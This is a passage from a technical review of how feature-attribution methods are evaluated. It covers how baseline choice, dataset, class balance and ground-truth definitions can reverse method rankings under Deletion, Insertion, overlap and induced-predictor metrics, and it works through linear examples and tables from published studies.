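Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested attribution methods on two language models, Llama and Mistral. They first point out a flaw in existing versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which treat each word's attribution as the probability of keeping or removing that word. A method with larger scores therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and Saliency kept 21, so the random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.087, where higher is better).

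Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling every map so that each method keeps the same expected share of words, but the metrics still disagreed somewhat. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average for comprehensiveness on both models but not for sufficiency. On one of the models, Saliency tied for first on sufficiency and came last on comprehensiveness, slightly below random scores. The last place means little because all the comprehensiveness averages lay between 0.490 and 0.520.

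They also calculated Deletion and Insertion for three datasets, using the rate at which the predicted class changed. In this version a high Deletion score and a low Insertion score are better. On Mistral, raw attention has the best average for Deletion and Saliency has the best average for Insertion, which looks like a standard ranking reversal. The separate datasets tell a different story:

| Dataset | Deletion: attention | Deletion: Saliency | Insertion: attention | Insertion: Saliency |
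|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | **0.272** | 0.190 | **0.086** | 0.106 |
| SST2 (single sentences) | **0.355** | 0.283 | **0.186** | 0.209 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.278 | **0.306** | 0.156 | **0.104** |
| Average | **0.302** | 0.259 | 0.143 | **0.140** |

Insertion and Deletion rank Attention and Saliency the same way on every dataset. Attention scores better on IMDb and SST2, and Saliency scores better on BoolQ. The metrics' averages across datasets conflict only because Saliency's lead on BoolQ is large under Insertion and small under Deletion.

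The full rankings show the same effect. On Mistral, the rank correlation between Deletion and Insertion across all nine methods, including random scores, is 0.67 on IMDb, 0.72 on SST2 and 0.98 on BoolQ, but only 0.33 for the averaged scores. On Llama, it is 0.68, 0.81 and 0.95 on the same datasets and 0.63 for the averaged scores.

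## Can one metric reverse its own ranking?

A metric can reverse its own ranking when its settings change. Under metrics that remove features, a different baseline can move a method from first place to last. The attribution map that scores best on Infidelity also depends on the perturbations used, and the top-ranked method in Tomsett and colleagues' test depended on the replacement colour.

### Eleven baselines on ImageNet

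Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers kept the network, the images and the maps the same and changed only the baseline:

| Kind of baseline | What replaces the pixels |
|---|---|
| Noise | Uniform or normal random values |
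| Single colour | Zero, the dataset's mean or median colour, or a random colour |
| Local | The image's own average colour, or pixels shuffled within the whole image or a small area |
| Spectral | The image with the strength or the phase of its frequencies scrambled |

The order of the methods changed considerably from one baseline to the next under Deletion, but much less under Insertion. The researchers repeated the test on a vision transformer with nine baselines and 6,000 maps. Compared with the ResNet-50, the order was just as unstable under Deletion and less stable under Insertion.

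Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, seem to have found the opposite. They report that on ImageNet, Deletion scores from masking pixels with a constant colour correlate at 0.87 with scores from blurring them and at 0.85 with scores from using random values. They conclude that different baselines mostly give redundant information, and advise choosing one that suits the data.

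But they calculated these correlations across images, separately for each method, and then averaged them. Such a correlation shows whether the same images get high scores under both baselines, not whether the methods keep the same ranking. Suppose that with a constant colour as the baseline, method A scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three images, and method B scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With blurring, A's scores rise to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and B's stay the same. The correlation between the two baselines is 1 for both methods, yet the ranking has reversed.

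### A linear model is enough

Picard and colleagues show that the problem occurs even in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting feature $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best order for Deletion starts with the largest contribution. InputXGradient, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE (which hides random parts of the input and averages the outputs) all produce this order.

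Suppose the evaluator instead adds noise to the feature, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise averages ½, so the expected change is $w_i/2$, whatever the feature's value. According to their second proposition, the best order then starts with the largest weight, which is the order Saliency and SmoothGrad produce.

An example has weights (3, 1, 2), no constant term and the input (1, 5, 1), which gives an output of 10.

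| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Input | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Size of change, set to zero | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Expected size of change, noise added | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Feature 2 comes first with the zero baseline and last with added noise. If the evaluator alters the features one after another and averages the total change over the three steps, the two kinds of map trade places:

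| Baseline | Contribution map (order 2, 1, 3) | Slope map (order 1, 3, 2) | Better (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.67 | 6.00 | Contribution map |
| Added uniform noise | 1.83 | 2.33 | Slope map |

The table uses the size of the change because the second proposition has a sign error. The first feature in the order affects all $d$ steps, the second affects $d - 1$, and so on. With $u_i$ for the $i$-th feature in the order, the summed Deletion scores are

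$$\text{zero: } d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i}, \qquad \text{noise: } d\,f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}$$

A lower Deletion score is better. With the zero baseline, the minus sign means that the largest contribution should come first. The published proof omits this minus sign, but its conclusion is correct. With the noise baseline there is no minus sign, because adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so putting the largest weight first gives the highest and therefore worst score. In the example, the average output is 12.33 for the slope map and 11.83 for the contribution map, so the contribution map would score better under both baselines. The proposition becomes correct if the evaluator subtracts the noise or, with positive weights, measures the size of the change.

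The proposition also describes a different operation from the one listed among the experiments' baselines, which replaces the pixel with noise. In a linear model, replacing a feature with uniform noise changes the output by $w_i(x_i - ½)$ on average. In the example, the changes are 1.5, 4.5 and 1, so feature 2 is first again. But replacement can still reverse the ranking. If the baseline is 5 instead of 0, replacing feature 2 leaves the output unchanged, while replacing the other two changes it by 12 and 8.

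### Why Insertion looks stable

In the linear model, Insertion should depend on the baseline as much as Deletion does. Picard and colleagues attribute Insertion's stability on the ResNet-50 to out-of-distribution inputs. At every step, they measured how far the altered image was from the nearest training image, using the network's internal features instead of raw pixels. On average, images that were far out of distribution contributed 80% of the Insertion score and 20% of the Deletion score.

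The difference follows largely from where each procedure starts. Deletion starts with the intact photograph and a high output, which soon falls if the map is good, so most of the area under the curve comes from nearly complete images. Insertion starts with only the baseline. The output may rise quickly, but much of the area comes from images that are still missing large parts of the photograph.

Insertion favours maps whose pixel order makes a strange image recognisable in as few steps as possible. If this task is much the same from any baseline, the ranking will be stable, even if it is weak evidence of how the network treats ordinary photographs.

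The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Picard and colleagues show that Insertion is more stable and that its score comes from unusual images, but they don't vary how unusual the images are while holding everything else constant. An older result suggests another possible cause. Gevaert and colleagues point out that inserting the most important features first is the same as removing the least important ones first, if the evaluator continues to the end. Tomsett and colleagues' least-relevant-first ranking was also stable, even though their images were mostly intact. However, they compared only two kinds of replacement.

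### Removing information without producing strange images

A good baseline should remove the information in a feature while keeping the image similar to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the first by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and the second by the same nearest-image distance as before. No existing baseline did well on both measures. The more information a baseline removed, the further it pushed the images out of distribution.

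A baseline such as grey or noise may look empty to a person without being neutral to the network. An image that consists only of the baseline should leave the network undecided between classes, but the ResNet-50 confidently predicted particular classes for most of the baselines tested.

Filling the gap with a realistic image from a generative model doesn't solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the evaluator removes the snow, the generative model replaces it with new snow. It may also replace a removed dog with snow, which adds evidence for "husky". In another example, one map selected random pixels and another selected a coherent region. The generative model restored the same content for both, so they would get almost the same Deletion score.

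Picard and colleagues conclude that a baseline should depend on the network but not on the image. They construct one by searching for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert (f_\ell \circ \mathcal{F}^{-1})(r e^{i\varphi}) \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*})$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a list of frequencies into an image. The frequencies' strengths $r$ are fixed at the dataset's average, which keeps the image fairly natural, and the search adjusts only their phases $\varphi$. If the search succeeds, the last layer receives only zeros and returns its built-in constants. The researchers made such baselines for nine networks, and the images differed greatly between networks.

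The new baseline improved on the existing ones by removing more information and staying closer to the training data, although the search was designed to achieve something close to the first improvement. Picard and colleagues do not test whether the baseline makes rankings more stable or more accurate. Each network also needs its own baseline, which complicates comparisons between networks.

### Subtracting Deletion from Insertion

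In 2024, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed an earlier remedy, the Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG), which is the Insertion score minus the Deletion score. According to Picard and colleagues, Blücher's team found that the ranking of six methods varied with the baseline when either metric was used alone, and that SRG made the ranking more consistent.

Picard and colleagues tested SRG with 12 methods and 10 baselines on ImageNet and found it as unstable as the metrics it combines. They suggest that the earlier study found more stability because it did not include baselines that remove a lot of information.

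The linear example shows why subtracting one score from the other can't be a general solution. With the zero baseline, SRG is higher for the contribution map (5.33) than for the slope map (2.00). If the evaluator subtracts uniform noise from the features instead, SRG is higher for the slope map (1.67) than for the contribution map (0.67). The Insertion and Deletion rankings reverse together, so the ranking by their difference reverses too.

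### The same reversal on time series

Baer et al. tested five attribution methods on four datasets from the UCR archive: FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices. They used two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and 300 test series per class. Their metric, the degradation score, is a close relative of SRG:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i^{\text{least}} - p_i^{\text{most}}\right)$$

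Here $p_i^{\text{least}}$ is the probability of the predicted class after step $i$ when the evaluator replaces the least relevant points first, and $p_i^{\text{most}}$ is that probability when the most relevant points go first. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Baer et al. stopped after replacing half of each series.

They tried six ways of replacing points. On Wafer, two of them gave these scores, where the Gaussian noise has the same mean and spread as the series itself:

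| Network | Replacement | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | GradientShap | Feature Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Zero | −0.019 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.050 | **0.138** |
| ResNet | Gaussian noise | −0.060 | −0.105 | 0.006 | **0.084** | −0.164 |
| InceptionTime | Zero | 0.024 | 0.079 | 0.044 | 0.050 | **0.278** |
| InceptionTime | Gaussian noise | 0.016 | −0.098 | 0.119 | **0.177** | −0.204 |

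Feature Occlusion ranks first when the replacement is zeros and last when it is noise. The rank correlation between the two orderings is −0.6. Random error is an unlikely explanation, because for each replacement the five methods rank in the same order on both networks.

A linear model could not have produced this reversal. The series have a mean of zero, so the noise does too. Both replacements would therefore change a linear model's output by the same amount on average. The networks must be responding to the noise itself, perhaps because it adds rapid fluctuations that the original series did not have.

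### When one class supplies most of the score

The average score can also hide large differences between classes. On FordB, InceptionTime's scores for Integrated Gradients, GradientShap and Feature Occlusion were clearly positive for one class, while its scores for Saliency and SmoothGrad were mostly negative for that class. All five methods scored close to zero for the other class, so the ranking depended almost entirely on the first.

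To expose such cases, Baer et al. subtract a penalty from the average. For two classes with mean scores $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0$ and $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1$, the adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lvert \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0 \right\rvert$$

When both classes have the same number of series, as here, this is simply the score of the worse class. The better class's score then follows from the published averages. For Feature Occlusion:

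| Dataset and network | Replacement | Average | Better class | Worse class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.205 | 0.411 | −0.001 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.103 | 0.191 | 0.015 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Local mean | 0.329 | 0.620 | 0.038 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Gaussian noise | −0.164 | 0.039 | −0.367 |

On FordA, the average of 0.205 isn't representative of either class. The average also depends on the mix of classes. In Wafer's full test set, 89% of the series belong to one class, so scoring the whole set could give a very different average from scoring 300 series per class.

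Baer et al. suspect that a network learns to associate certain values with certain classes. If it associates values near zero with class 0, replacing important points with zeros would leave a class 0 prediction unchanged or strengthen it, however accurate the attribution map. Their tests, which replaced points with constants from −2 to 2, fit this idea. On Wafer with InceptionTime, Feature Occlusion's score for the worse class was −0.423 when the constant was −1.5 and 0.056 when it was 1. These results show that the replacement value affects the score, but they don't show what the network has learned about that value.

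Another possibility is that the maps really are better for one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, using artificial series in which they had placed the distinguishing pattern. The pattern had the same shape in both classes but was twice as strong or twice as long in class 1. A score for how well the maps located the pattern was better for class 1 in seven of eight datasets, so part of the difference between classes is real. But the degradation score was better for class 0 in six of the eight. This means the degradation score was usually better for the wrong class, at least if a good map should cover the whole pattern. A network may need only part of the pattern, such as the point where the level changes.

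### Do rankings carry over to other datasets and networks?

A benchmark ranking is useful to other people only if it holds for their data and network. The three largest comparisons on images seem to have conflicting results on whether rankings carry over to other data and networks.

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight image datasets and found that results varied strongly between datasets. The clearest case is DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, two closely related methods. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on one reference image. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several reference images, which takes much longer. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of images under most metrics. On CIFAR-10, the difference was much smaller. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on most images under almost every metric.

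Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight methods by removing the most or the least relevant pixels first. For their main comparison, they crossed three datasets (satellite images, food and ImageNet) with three convolutional networks, and called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong:

| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
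| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Guided Backpropagation, for instance, did very well on ImageNet with VGG-19 but ranked third from last on food images with the same type of network. Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, which fills removed pixels with a noisy estimate based on their neighbours. It produced no strong correlations either across four combinations of dataset, network and removal order.

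When a single ResNet-18 was trained on the satellite images, the ranking after 200 rounds differed only slightly from those after 100 and 150. If the low correlations between networks were mainly sampling noise, the ranking would probably have changed more between these stages too.

Klein and colleagues, by contrast, report that rankings in LATEC usually carry over between datasets and architectures but not between types of data. LIME's mean rank under the 11 faithfulness metrics, for example, was 14.7 out of 17 on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds.

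The designs differ in ways that explain part of the disagreement:

| | Gevaert and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Klein and colleagues (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Datasets | 8, from small digits to large photographs | 4, all photographs | 3, including retinal scans |
| Networks | One per dataset, of three designs | 6, all convolutional | 3, including a transformer |
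| Metrics | 13 | 2 | 20 |

Gevaert and colleagues' results conflict least with LATEC. Klein and colleagues limit their claim to data of similar size and character, and 28×28 handwritten digits have little in common with 224×224 colour photographs. Gevaert and colleagues found fewer differences among their three datasets of large photographs. They also used a different network for each image size, so the reversal between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT could come from the network as well as the data.

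The conflict with Duan and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because both studies used ImageNet and the same collection of satellite images. Some of the conflict comes from which methods they tested. Klein and colleagues name two exceptions to their rule, LRP and the methods based on activation maps, whose ranks changed between architectures. Duan and colleagues included LRP and Guided Grad-CAM, which uses activation maps, so the exceptions make up a quarter of their methods. On ImageNet, LRP was the worst method with one network and did much better with the other two. Duan and colleagues also left out methods such as LIME and KernelShap, which rank near the bottom on most of LATEC's image metrics. Including them would probably have made the rankings look more alike.

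The threshold of 0.8 is also strict. If one of eight methods falls from first to fifth and the others keep their relative order, the correlation is 0.76, which Duan and colleagues count as moderate. Klein and colleagues call the differences between their rankings minimal but use no such threshold. They published all 378,000 of their scores, so someone could calculate the same correlations for both studies and see how much of the conflict remains.

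The time-series scores of Baer et al. suggest that whether a metric reverses its own ranking may also depend on the baseline. When they replaced points with zeros, the methods ranked in the same order for seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network: Feature Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, GradientShap, SmoothGrad, Saliency. In the eighth, only the last two swapped places. When they used Gaussian noise instead, Feature Occlusion ranked first in all four combinations on FordA and FordB but last or next to last in the four on Wafer and ElectricDevices.

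With a zero baseline, the three methods that measure contributions consistently rank above the two that measure slopes, as the linear model predicts. The ranking could stay the same across datasets because the same baseline favours the same methods each time, so its consistency doesn't prove that it is correct.

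## Would a known correct answer settle the ranking?

A known correct answer can expose bad attribution maps, but it doesn't settle the ranking. Mercier and colleagues had no correct maps. Other researchers have created such maps by planting a signal in artificial data or by building a model by hand. They still have to decide how to score a map that is partly correct, and sometimes what the correct answer is.

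### Planting a signal in artificial time series

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early benchmark of this kind. Most of its series have 50 channels and 50 time steps of random background, such as white noise or a noisy sine wave. In the basic design, the researchers added 1 to a block of values in one class and subtracted 1 from the block in the other. The block covers more than 35% of the values in the easier datasets and less than 5% in some others. Combining ten arrangements with seven kinds of background gave 70 datasets.

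The researchers trained two recurrent networks, which read a series step by step, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They scored ten attribution methods and a random control, using only networks with an accuracy above 95%. For each map, they highlighted the top features that together hold a given share of the total attribution, and calculated

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R_{\text{hit}}}{R_{\text{hit}} + R_{\text{false}}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{R_{\text{hit}}}{R_{\text{hit}} + R_{\text{missed}}}$$

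Here $R_{\text{hit}}$ is the attribution on highlighted features inside the planted block, $R_{\text{false}}$ is the attribution on highlighted features outside it, and $R_{\text{missed}}$ is the attribution on block features that were not highlighted.

Most methods did badly, usually finding the right time steps but giving high scores to nearly every channel at those steps. The network's architecture affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did, and many results were close to random. Ismail and colleagues improved the attribution maps by scoring the time steps first and then the channels within the important steps.

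They also measured how fast accuracy fell when they replaced the top features with fresh background. On one dataset with the convolutional network, this test ranked three standard methods in exactly the opposite order to the planted answer:

| Method | Area under precision and recall (higher is better) | Area under accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | **0.344** | 68.3 |
| Saliency | 0.331 | 64.9 |
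| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | **64.0** |

Out-of-distribution inputs are a less likely cause here than in most removal tests, because the same process generated the replacement values and the background. They could still be the cause, because the training data contained no blocks with holes in them. On a second dataset, the two tests agreed on two of the three pairs.

### Overlap scores can reverse the ranking too

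Until recently, each study wrote its own code for planting signals. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that does this in a standard way. The package adds a pattern, such as a pulse, to a background and records the pattern's position. It offers eight scores for how well an attribution map matches that position.

These scores can disagree even when the right answer is certain. Suppose that a series has ten time steps and the signal is at steps 4 to 6:

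| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Seven of the eight scores give these results:

| Score | What it measures | Map A | Map B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the highest value is inside the signal | 1 | 0 | A |
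| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of all attribution inside the signal | 0.83 | 0.69 | A |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Share of the top three steps inside the signal | 0.33 | 0.67 | B |
| AUC-ROC | Chance that a signal step outranks a background step | 0.57 | 0.86 | B |
| Normalized attribution correspondence | Mean value inside the signal, in standard deviations above the map's mean | 0.72 | 1.05 | B |
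| Mean absolute error | Distance from the signal row (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean squared error | Squared distance from the signal row (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.16 | B |

Map A's highest value falls inside the signal, but the map misses two thirds of it. Map B covers the whole signal but has its highest value outside it. Map A is more useful to an engineer who checks only the top-scored moment, and Map B to one who has to mark the full length of a fault.

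Technical details can also affect the ranking. Dividing each map by its largest value first gives B the lower absolute error (0.175 against 0.22). The eighth score, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on how the evaluator connects the points. B scores higher with steps (0.75 against 0.53), but A scores higher with straight lines (0.54 against 0.38).

The choice of test inputs can have a similar effect. Relevance mass and rank accuracy come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes. On all correctly answered questions, Guided Grad-CAM had a mean rank accuracy of 0.52, just behind Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, both at 0.53. When the region to be found covered more than 1,000 pixels, Guided Grad-CAM scored highest of the three at 0.68, compared with 0.65 for Integrated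 Gradients and 0.63 for Guided Backpropagation. The benchmark also has two versions of the correct answer, the object that the question is about and all the objects in the scene.

### Does the model use the planted signal?

The main objection to planted signals is that they show where the information is, not what the model uses. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that the test assumes a trained model uses all the planted features and nothing else, which nobody can guarantee.

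A model may use only part of the signal. In one of Baer and colleagues' artificial datasets, the classes differed in how long a raised level lasted. Both networks classified every test series correctly, but for the class with the longer pattern, the maps overlapped with the pattern hardly better than random maps did. Those maps may still be accurate if the network needs only the points where the level changes and the maps mark those points. Across the study's datasets and classes, the correlation between overlap and the degradation score was weak, from −0.18 to 0.29.

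Baer warns that a network can also take shortcuts based on accidental differences between the classes, such as in their overall spread. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, created such a shortcut on purpose by placing shapes on textured backgrounds. About 95% of a convolutional network's attribution fell on the shape when every shape appeared equally often on every background, but only about 50% did when certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds. An evaluator who knew only the shapes' positions would have blamed the attribution methods for a change in what the network had learned.

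### Building the model by hand

Zhang and colleagues respond by designing both the data and the network, setting the network's weights by hand so that they know which features it uses. Lee and colleagues apply the same idea in a collection of small tests. Most of the tabular tests pair artificial data with a hand-built network that shows one behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. Where a complete correct attribution map exists, a method is scored by its mean squared difference from that map.

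Such tests can find plain errors. In one, some features cannot affect the predicted class, so their attributions should be 0. Captum's DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 because it applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to 0. On trained networks the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark without hand-built models would probably have missed the fault.

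When features interact, though, even a hand-built model doesn't have a single correct map. Lee and colleagues calculate the correct map by resetting features to zero one after another, and the result depends on the order. In their interaction test, a switch $c$ sets the weight of a feature $x$. Suppose that the weight is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$. For $x = 2$ and $c = 1$, the output is 6, which can be divided in several ways:

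| Rule | Credit for $x$ | Credit for $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reset $x$ first | 6 | 0 |
| Reset $c$ first | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value (average of the two orders) | 4 | 2 |

The benchmark resets $x$ first, which gives a map of (6, 0) an error of 0 and the Shapley map an error of 4. Resetting $c$ first would give them errors of 16 and 4, respectively, and reverse the ranking. In the published results, Integrated Gradients has an error of 0 on this test and ShapleyValueSampling has an error of 0.073.

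In the test where one feature cancels another, the benchmark uses the opposite order and resets the cancelling feature first. ShapleyValueSampling wins this test, with an error of 0.055 against 0.175. According to Lee and colleagues, gradient-based methods give both features a score of 0 when they cancel. That is the correct answer if the cancelled feature is reset first, so Integrated Gradients would probably have won this test too if the benchmark had not switched the order.

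Other benchmarks favor a different kind of map. For its non-linear datasets, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) defines the correct map as the input multiplied by the gradient of the function that generated the labels. This is the InputXGradient formula, applied to that function instead of the trained network. A map of the gradient alone would therefore score badly even if it were exact.

Hand-built models are also less realistic, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to real networks. Their language-model test illustrates the problem. They trained a small model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". In the strictest version, FeatureAblation put all its attribution on that word, but the model solved only 8% of a set of maths problems, down from about 50%. A milder version kept its maths ability, but the word's share of the attribution fell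 to 8%. Although the scores changed, the five methods ranked in the same order on both versions.

### InterpretTime against a planted answer

InterpretTime (Turbé et al., 2023) ranks methods by replacing the points each one scores highest in a time series with random noise and measuring how far the model's output falls. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, tested it on artificial series for which the correct answer is known. Each series has eight channels and 500 time steps. Two of the channels contain a stretch of 100 steps with faster waves, whose frequencies determine the class, so 5% of the values matter.

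Serramazza and colleagues could not reproduce the original results on this data. With ResNet, all nine methods scored between 0.367 and 0.380, while random maps scored 0.371. As the noise spread, all four classifiers began to assign every series to the same class. The original study had added noise to the training data so that the models would tolerate it. Serramazza and colleagues left this step out because it can't be applied to models that are already trained. The procedure therefore depends on special training, and the failure doesn't mean the original results were wrong.

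Which method ranked first also depended on the replacement values. On recordings of people lifting weights, a different method came first under each of three kinds of noise, even with the same classifier. The researchers therefore tried six replacements, dropped those under which the maps did not beat random ones by at least 15%, and averaged the rest. The resulting ranking is clearer, partly because this procedure discards the replacements that show no clear difference.

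On the artificial data, the revised scores mostly agree with the planted answer. The correlations below are calculated from the published scores, using average precision for the planted answer:

| Classifier | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MiniRocket | 4 | 1.00 |
| ConvTran | 9 | 0.83 |
| ResNet | 9 | 0.75 |
| dResNet | 5 | 0.30 |

This is better agreement than Baer and colleagues found, but they compared scores for individual series, and averaging over 1,000 series removes much of the noise.

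The low value for dResNet comes mainly from dCAM, a method designed for this type of network. dCAM was the best at locating the planted stretch, with an average precision of 0.396 against 0.154 for the next best method. But in the perturbation test it scored 0.393, about the same as random maps (0.391). It ranks first again on InterpretTime's second score, which also depends on whether the lowest-scored points are unimportant.

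dCAM's lead on the planted answer also depended on how the other methods were set up. Serramazza and colleagues divided each channel into 5 to 20 blocks and gave every point in a block the same attribution. This raised ShapleyValueSampling's average precision on dResNet from 0.131 to 0.584, well above dCAM. The design of the data probably contributed, because the planted signal is itself a block of consecutive points in a channel.

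### Testing maps by their usefulness

Serramazza and colleagues also tested whether the best-ranked methods were useful in practice. The weightlifting data have 50 channels, which track the horizontal and vertical positions of 25 body parts. The researchers averaged the attributions in each channel, kept the eight channels with the highest averages and retrained the classifiers on those:

| Channels | ResNet | ConvTran | MiniRocket |
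|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.615 | 0.831 | 0.805 |
| Eight chosen by attribution | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.810 |
| Eight chosen by experts | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.769 |

The maps contained useful information, since classifiers trained on eight channels did about as well as those trained on 50, or better. But the test can't rank the two methods used, ShapleyValueSampling and FeatureAblation, because both chose the same eight channels. Retraining classifiers on channels chosen by lower-ranked methods would have shown whether a better rank leads to a better selection, but the researchers did not do this.

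The experts' channels and the automatically chosen ones had only three in common, yet the two sets gave similar accuracy. Different sets of features can carry much the same information, so real data may have no single correct selection.

### Can an explanation reproduce the model?

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer propose a way to evaluate explanations without a correct map. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from that explanation.

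For Shapley values and LIME, they plot each feature's attributions against its values in the training data and average them in 20 bins. This gives a curve $c_j$ for each feature $j$. Adding the curves produces a new predictor:

$$g(x) = a + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

The constant $a$ only sets the average level. The score is the $R^2$ between $g$ and the original model on unseen data, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The study also includes two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence plots the model's average output as one feature changes, and accumulated local effects adds up small changes in the output.

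Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, Shapley values scored 0.80, accumulated local effects 0.71, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. LIME scored low largely because its regression shrinks the coefficients, which changes the scale of its curves. When the researchers rescaled each curve, LIME rose to 0.76 and Shapley values to 0.82.

This metric also has an ideal explanation. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible predictor of this form. Partial dependence beat Shapley values on all five artificial designs with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average. Shapley values did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are related.

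Adding separate curves also leaves out interactions. For example, if $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$ and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the second term accounts for half the variance. No sum of separate curves can capture any of that term, so the highest possible score is 0.5.

#### Why the correlation with Infidelity is both 0.12 and 0.43

Selbæk and Hammer found a correlation of 0.12 between their scores and Infidelity when they ranked all combinations of dataset, model, method and data split together. The correlation was 0.43 when they ranked only the four methods within each dataset, model and split, then averaged over 1,040 such groups.

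The pooled figure mixes differences between methods with differences between datasets. Infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, whereas $R^2$ has no units. Eight of the datasets have probabilities as outputs, and five have quantities such as house prices or wind speed, so their Infidelity scores probably differ greatly in size. A small example shows the effect:

| Dataset | Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | $R^2$ (higher is better) |
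|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 0.8 |

Within each dataset, both metrics rank method A first, so the correlation is 1. Across all four rows it is −0.6, because dataset 2 has higher values on both metrics. The within-group correlation of 0.43 is the relevant one for choosing a method, and it indicates moderate agreement.

#### Known order instead of a known answer

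Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether each metric ranked the original higher. Tomsett and colleagues' reliability tests asked whether a metric is consistent, whereas this one asks whether it is right. The damage consisted of adding noise to the curves or shuffling each curve's values:

| Metric | Original ranked above noisy version | Original ranked above shuffled version |
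|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Induced predictor | 96% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 89% | 35% |
| Sparseness | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | 33% | 28% |

The noise in the middle column is as large as the variation in the curve. Maps that concentrate on a few features score better on sparseness and complexity, and noise can make a map more concentrated. Sensitivity passes because the damage makes the maps less stable, but a constant map would still score perfectly on it.

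Infidelity usually ranked the shuffled explanation above the original. Selbæk and Hammer think this happened because the metric mainly tests the sizes of the effects, which shuffling leaves unchanged. A mismatch between slopes and contributions may also have played a part, as it did on the pump, because the researchers tested contributions such as Shapley values with fairly small Gaussian noise.

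## How can methods be compared fairly when metrics disagree?

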